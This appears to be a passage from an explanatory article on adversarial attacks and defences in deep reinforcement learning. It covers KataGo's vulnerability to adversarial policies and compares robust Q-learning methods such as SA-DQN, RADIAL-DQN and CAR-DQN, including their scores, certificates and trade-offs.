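The attacker's success rate falls as KataGo searches more positions, but search is a slow and incomplete protection. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

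A likely reason is that the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in all of them, searching more positions does not correct the mistake until the search reaches the capture. Adding search to a Q-network would probably have the same limitation, because the network would still have to evaluate the positions where the search ends.

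Retraining protected KataGo from the attacker it had seen but not from new ones. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that uses a different strategy, leading KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. They also trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits.

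The team then tested whether the convolutional layers caused the weakness, since they process the board in small patches and may have trouble following a ring. They trained a professional-strength Go program with a transformer instead, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect self-play training. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely encounter a ring under attack, and so get little training in defending one.

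## Robust Q-networks: what the defences achieve and what they cost

Attacks on a Q-network's input are easier to describe in advance than all the strategies that might beat KataGo, because the perturbation budget defines exactly which inputs the attacker may show the network. Since 2020, researchers have used this definition to train networks against every permitted change to the input, and in some cases to prove that no permitted change can alter the agent's action.

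### An unchanged world and a falsified state

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined the state-adversarial decision process, on which most later defences build. It adds two things to the usual states, actions and rewards. B(s) is the set of states that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s, and ν is the attacker's rule for picking one of them:

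$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \nu(s_t)\in B(s_t)$$

The agent chooses its action from the falsified state ν(s), but the environment's next state depends on the true state s. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with a GPS error that plans a sensible route from where it seems to be and drives into a wall. In Atari, B(s) contains every input in which each pixel's brightness is within ε of its true value.

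In ordinary reinforcement learning, some policy is always best from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no such policy when each policy faces its own strongest attacker. In their example, three states form a ring, and the agent can stay or move to the next state. It earns 1 point for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can make any state look like any other, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

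| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, attacked | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, attacked | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, attacked | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best ordinary policy moves on from state 1 and stays in the other two. The attacker can make every choice wrong by showing the agent state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in either of the others. An agent that chooses at random ignores what it sees, so it earns a point half the time whatever the attacker does.

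A policy is worth 100 from states 2 and 3 only if it always stays there, whatever state the attacker shows it. It must therefore stay even when it sees state 1, so it earns nothing if it starts in state 1. Choosing at random is worth 50 from state 1, so no policy is best from all three states.

The proof has a narrow scope. In a problem this small, each starting state still has a best policy, and the conflict arises only when a single policy must be best from all of them. The attacker is also unusually strong, because the agent's observations give it no information about which state it is in. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a different definition of "best", or policies that use the agent's history, might avoid the conflict.

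### Four training objectives

The simplest defence is to attack the agent while it trains and put the altered screens in the replay memory. Behzadan and Munir had seen agents recover from light interference during training, but Zhang and colleagues found that this defence did not protect agents against a stronger attack. They altered half the training frames and tested the agents with ten-step projected gradient descent (PGD). The agents scored −21 in Pong and 0 in Freeway. Even without an attack, their Pong score had fallen from 21 to 10.

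Zhang and colleagues instead changed the loss. Their SA-DQN adds a penalty to the ordinary DQN loss. If a* is the action the network prefers on the true screen s, the penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

The inner part finds the altered screen ŝ on which a* has the smallest lead over the best other action, or trails it by the most. If c is 1 and a* still leads by 0.2 on that screen, the penalty is −0.2, and training keeps lowering it until the lead reaches 1.

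This penalty can conflict with the Bellman target. If the true values of two actions differ by 0.04, as those of the best two do on average in Seaquest, requiring a lead of 1 makes the Q-values less accurate. The penalty also protects whichever action the network currently prefers, even if that action is wrong.

The formula requires the program to find the worst altered screen. The program can use PGD to search for a harmful alteration, though it may miss the worst one, or it can calculate bounds that no alteration can exceed. For example, suppose an output is 2x − y, both inputs are 0.5, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and −y lies between −0.6 and −0.4, so the output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A program can pass such ranges through a whole network, layer by layer. The final range is certain to contain every possible output, but it is usually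 too wide because it allows for combinations of intermediate values that no single input could produce.

RADIAL-DQN, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, uses these ranges in its loss. Suppose the preferred action's value must lie between 14.8 and 15.3, and another action's between 14.6 and 15.0. The ranges overlap, so an attacker may be able to reverse their order. RADIAL-DQN adds a penalty for this overlap to the ordinary loss. Once the preferred action's range lies entirely above the others, no permitted alteration can change the action.

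WocaR-DQN (2022) also estimates each action's worst-case return under attack. It combines this estimate with the usual Bellman target and adds a penalty like SA-DQN's. The agent can then prefer routes on which a successful attack would do less harm, whereas SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN only try to stop attacks from changing the agent's actions.

The fourth defence, CAR-DQN, has no separate penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, replaced the error on the true screen with the largest error on any permitted alteration of it:

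$$L=\sum_i \alpha_i\, e_i, \qquad e_i=\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|\,r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a';\theta^-)-Q(\hat s,a_i;\theta)\Big|, \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(e_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j/\lambda)}$$

The Bellman target still comes from the true screens, so the network learns to give an altered screen the same value as the original. The weights α make training focus on the steps with the largest errors. With λ = 1, two steps with errors of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A very small λ puts nearly all the weight on the step with the largest error in the batch, and a very large one weights all steps almost equally.

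### Scores with and without an attack

In the extended 2025 version of the CAR-DQN paper, Li and colleagues compared all four defences on the same four games, using the versions that calculate bounds. Each pair of figures gives the average score over 50 episodes without an attack, then the score under ten-step PGD with ε = 1/255 (one brightness level in an 8-bit image).

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
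|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 / −21 | 33.9 / 0 | 1,317 / 22 | 41,492 / 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 / 21 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 46,372 / 44,960 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21 / 21 | 33.1 / 33.3 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 46,224 / 45,990 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21 / 21 | 30.8 / 31.0 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 43,686 / 45,636 |
| CAR-DQN | 21 / 21 | 33.2 / 33.2 | 1,350 / 1,348 | 49,398 / 49,456 |

An attack that reduces an undefended DQN's score to almost nothing hardly affects the defended agents. The clean return (the score without an attack) fell most in Freeway, by 12 per cent for SA-DQN and 9 per cent for WocaR-DQN. In RoadRunner, every defended agent had a higher clean return than DQN. But each started from a standard network trained for 6 million steps and then trained for another 4.5 million, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

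The defences also require extra training, which took 27 hours for SA-DQN, 20 for WocaR-DQN, 14 for CAR-DQN and 12 for RADIAL-DQN on identical hardware.

Larger alterations show clearer differences. The next table is for alterations of ε = 5/255, which are still hard to see. It gives the lower of the scores under PGD and MinBest, the attack by Huang and colleagues that makes the preferred action less likely.

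| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | −19.6 | 27.7 | 1,030 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 4.9 | 29.0 | 733 | 23,248 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.6 | 29.0 | 1,041 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 21 | 27.6 | 1,191 | 15,592 |

CAR-DQN had trained only with budgets up to 1/255, so its results here are better than expected from its training alone. But it lost about two-thirds of its RoadRunner score, and no defence was best in all four games. SA-DQN had a perfect score in Pong with a budget of one brightness level (1/255) but lost nearly every point with a budget of five.

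Robustness also depends on how training finds the worst screen. CAR-DQN trained with PGD instead of bounds scored 43,286 in RoadRunner with changes of one brightness level, but only 2,574 under a PGD attack with changes of five. SA-DQN trained with PGD scored 20,482 at one level and 0 at three. The scores fell probably because PGD missed some harmful alterations during training and the network never learned to resist them.

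### Small average errors and harmful neighbours

Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a Q-network's values can be almost perfect on average even when nearly every state has a permitted alteration that makes the network prefer a wrong action. The design of CAR-DQN comes from this theorem.

Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and in each of them the right action is worth 1 point more than the wrong one. A network has the correct values everywhere except in 50 evenly spaced spikes, each 0.00001 wide, where it undervalues the right action by 2 points. The agent therefore chooses wrongly in 0.05 per cent of states, and the average error in the right action's value is only 0.001.

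The spikes are 0.02 apart, so every state lies within 0.01 of one. An attacker with a budget of 0.01 can therefore show the agent a state inside a spike at every decision, and the agent will choose wrongly every time. Random noise would land in a spike only once in 2,000 attempts. Ordinary training would also rarely sample a state inside a spike, since only about one in 63 batches of 32 random states would include one.

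Limiting a Q-network's largest error helps protect it from attack, but a low average of the squared error, or of any other fixed power of the error, doesn't, because large errors can be confined to ever narrower spikes. Li and colleagues proved both claims for an agent that can move left or right on a line from −1 to 1, where the right action changes at 0. If no value is wrong by more than a small amount δ, an attacker can cause mistakes only near 0, where the two actions are worth almost the same. In one version of the task, with δ and the attacker's budget both at 0.01, mistakes are possible on at most 2 per cent of the line.

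The theorem shows that a low average error does not guarantee safety under attack. It proves only that such a failure is possible, and it does not describe trained networks. In the example, the spikes are so narrow that the value would have to change by 400,000 points per unit of distance, and nobody has shown that training produces such a shape. A smooth network can also be easy to attack, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example.

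Value errors can't be measured during training, so Li and colleagues minimise the largest Bellman error, which bounds the largest value error. The bound is loose because at γ = 0.99 the value error can be 100 times as big. To guarantee that every value error stays below 0.02, half the average gap in Seaquest, the largest Bellman error would have to stay below 0.0002. CAR-DQN trains on batches of 32 recorded steps, so it only approximately minimises the largest Bellman error.

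The experiments help separate the effect of the method's altered screens from that of the extra weight it puts on the worst steps. The table shows results for RoadRunner, with the attack again at one brightness level.

| What training reduces | Clean return | Return under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on true screens | 43,795 | 0 |
| Largest error over altered screens, all steps weighted equally | 40,890 | 36,760 |
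| The same, with more weight on the worst steps (λ = 1) | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| The same, using only the worst step in each batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Most of the protection came from the altered screens. Giving the worst steps extra weight improved the result further, but using only the worst step wasted most of the data and roughly halved the score. In the other three games, equal weights gave attacked scores within 7 per cent of CAR-DQN's. The largest error close to each recorded screen therefore seems to matter most, and averaging that error over the recorded screens works fairly well.

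### Does robustness cost performance?

The three-state example suggests that an agent may have to give up some of its clean return to resist attacks. Li and colleagues argue that it need not, assuming that no permitted alteration can turn a state into one with a different best action. An agent with perfect Q-values would then choose correctly on every altered screen, so the best ordinary policy would also be the best robust one. The three-state example breaks this assumption because the attacker can show state 2, where staying is best, when the agent is in state 1.

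The assumption is more reasonable for some tasks than for others. In Atari, changing the brightness by one level can't hide or move a ball, so the right action stays the same and a person could still identify it. For the car with the faulty position, an error of a few metres may put its reported position on the other side of the wall, and training can't recover the missing information.

Li and colleagues defend the assumption by proving that exceptions occur only within a distance ε of states where two actions tie or where the true values jump. They call such states rare and estimate that the exceptions take up a share of about ε^d, where d is the number of inputs. For a screen, d is so large that this share would be tiny. But the estimate requires the ties to be isolated points. If the values change smoothly and neighbouring regions have different best actions, the ties form a boundary between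 the regions, and the share of states within ε of that boundary shrinks only in proportion to ε. Still, a wrong choice close to a tie loses little value, though many small losses can add up over a long game.

The 2025 version of the paper restates the assumption as a limit on the attacker, who may show the network only states with the same best action as the true state. This makes the theorem tidier, but it does not show how often a real attacker would stay within that limit.

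The Atari results agree with Li and colleagues for small budgets. CAR-DQN's scores with and without attacks rose together throughout training, in all four games and over five training runs. Zhang and colleagues' training also helped without an attacker on a simulated humanoid robot, where it raised PPO's return from 5,271 to 6,624.

In December 2025, however, a team with some of the same members, Li, Lv and colleagues, reported a large trade-off between performance and robustness in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They trained PPO agents on four simulated robots, either normally or against the strongest attacker they could compute, then tested each agent with six attacks and recorded its lowest score. The last column shows results for BARPO, the team's improved method.

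| Robot | Normal training: clean / worst attack | Strongest attacker: clean / worst attack | BARPO: clean / worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker lowered the clean return by between 32 and 72 per cent. Li and colleagues still hold that the best ordinary policy and the best robust policy are the same, and they attribute the loss to the way training searches for that policy. PPO improves its policy in small steps, and a very strong attacker lowers the return of most policies that lie between a poor robust one and a good robust one, so training gets stuck at the poor one. In a test problem with two states, this happened from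 about a third of the starting policies.

BARPO combines ordinary training with training against a less severe attacker, which changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible without aiming directly at the lowest return. Its clean returns were within 7 per cent of those from ordinary training, or better. This supports the explanation that much of the lost return came from the training method.

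A best policy that needs no compromise may therefore exist, even though current training doesn't find it. BARPO's agents still lost between a third and two-thirds of their return under the worst attack. These experiments used PPO with continuous actions, so they don't show that Q-networks have the same traps. The small reductions in performance in the Atari table don't settle this either, because they come from four games and mostly from very small budgets.

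### What a certificate guarantees

Tests only show how an agent copes with attacks that somebody has tried. The calculated bounds can guarantee that no attack within the budget, including one nobody has invented yet, will change the agent's choice on a given screen. This guarantee, called a certificate, holds when the lower bound on the preferred action's value is above the upper bound for every other action.

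Zhang and colleagues report the share of decisions in a game that are certified, meaning that no attack within a set limit can change the action. For SA-DQN with bounds, with changes of at most one brightness level per pixel, the share was 100 per cent in Pong and Freeway, 98 per cent in BankHeist and 48 per cent in RoadRunner. A share of 100 per cent guarantees that such an attack would not have changed the score of the recorded game. The attacker can't change the first action, so the second true screen is the same as before, and the same argument applies to every later decision.

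Certifying 98 per cent of decisions gives no such guarantee. If an attack succeeds at one of the uncertified decisions, the game continues through screens that the calculation never covered. Zhang and colleagues write that a certified total reward is out of reach for most tasks.

A decision without a certificate may still withstand an attack, because the bounds are usually too wide. SA-DQN kept its full score in RoadRunner under a 50-step PGD attack, although fewer than half of its decisions had certificates. The version of SA-DQN trained with PGD had no certified decisions in Pong and still scored a perfect 21 under attack.

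Certificates also hold only for the attack budget used to calculate them. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, SA-DQN's every decision in Pong was certified against changes of one brightness level, but it scored −19.6 when the attacker could make changes of five levels.

Finally, a certificate guarantees that the action will stay the same, whether or not it is a good one. An agent that always pressed the same button would have a certificate for every decision. Li and colleagues trained one Freeway network with the squared error and no altered screens. It scored 21.8 without an attack and 21.7 with one, compared with 33.9 for DQN. It had no certificates, but its steady, mediocre score may mean that its actions depended little on the screen, which may also be true of the PPO driver in *RoAd-RL*. Papers therefore need to report both clean and robust returns.

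### Weak attacks and other kinds of change

When a defence has no certificate, confidence in it depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it. The six tests of the Walker2d robot in the December 2025 paper show how much attack strength matters. SA-PPO is PPO with Zhang and colleagues' penalty added.

| Attack | PPO, no defence | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,662 | 4,875 | 4,732 |
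| Random noise | 4,628 | 4,907 | 4,718 |
| Guided by a value network | 4,584 | 5,029 | 4,727 |
| Largest change in the agent's action | 4,507 | 4,833 | 4,750 |
| Guided by a separately trained, robust value network | 1,062 | 2,775 | 4,646 |
| Learned attacker (SA-RL) | 719 | 3,356 | 4,285 |
| Learned attacker (PA-AD) | 336 | 997 | 2,699 |

PA-AD reduced SA-PPO's return to a fifth, but somebody who ran only the first five attacks would think SA-PPO kept more than half of it. Somebody who ran only the first three would conclude that even the undefended agent needed no defence.

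Zhang and colleagues describe one way an attack can fail even though the agent is unsafe. Many attacks use the gradient of a value network to choose how to change the input. If the network is inaccurate or its gradient is misleading, the attack moves the input in a useless direction and misses a harmful change. The researchers therefore trained a separate value network for testing.

Atari agents can look safer than they are for the same reason. In Pong, RADIAL-DQN scored a perfect 21 under PGD at five brightness levels, but 4.9 under MinBest. The 2026 Breakout tests by He and colleagues support this, since the best learned attackers did more damage to an undefended DQN than the fast gradient sign method did.

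The comparison of the four Q-network defences used only the PGD and MinBest attacks, neither of which plans ahead. Learned attackers might therefore lower the scores further, especially at five brightness levels, for which the comparison reports no certificates. They have less scope to lower the scores at one level, because at least 97 per cent of the decisions of all four agents in Freeway and BankHeist had certificates.

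Even a perfect defence within the budget does not cover changes outside it. If a white ball on a black background moves by one pixel, some brightness values change from 0 to 1, which is 255 times the usual budget. A person would hardly notice the move, but a certificate for changes of one brightness level does not apply to it. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) studied changes that do not depend on the agent's policy. It found that SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, then among the most robust agents, were still sensitive to them. An attacker could use such changes without access to the network, and some might occur by accident. The trimmed picture that Derstroff and colleagues used was such a change, though their agent had no defence against attacks.
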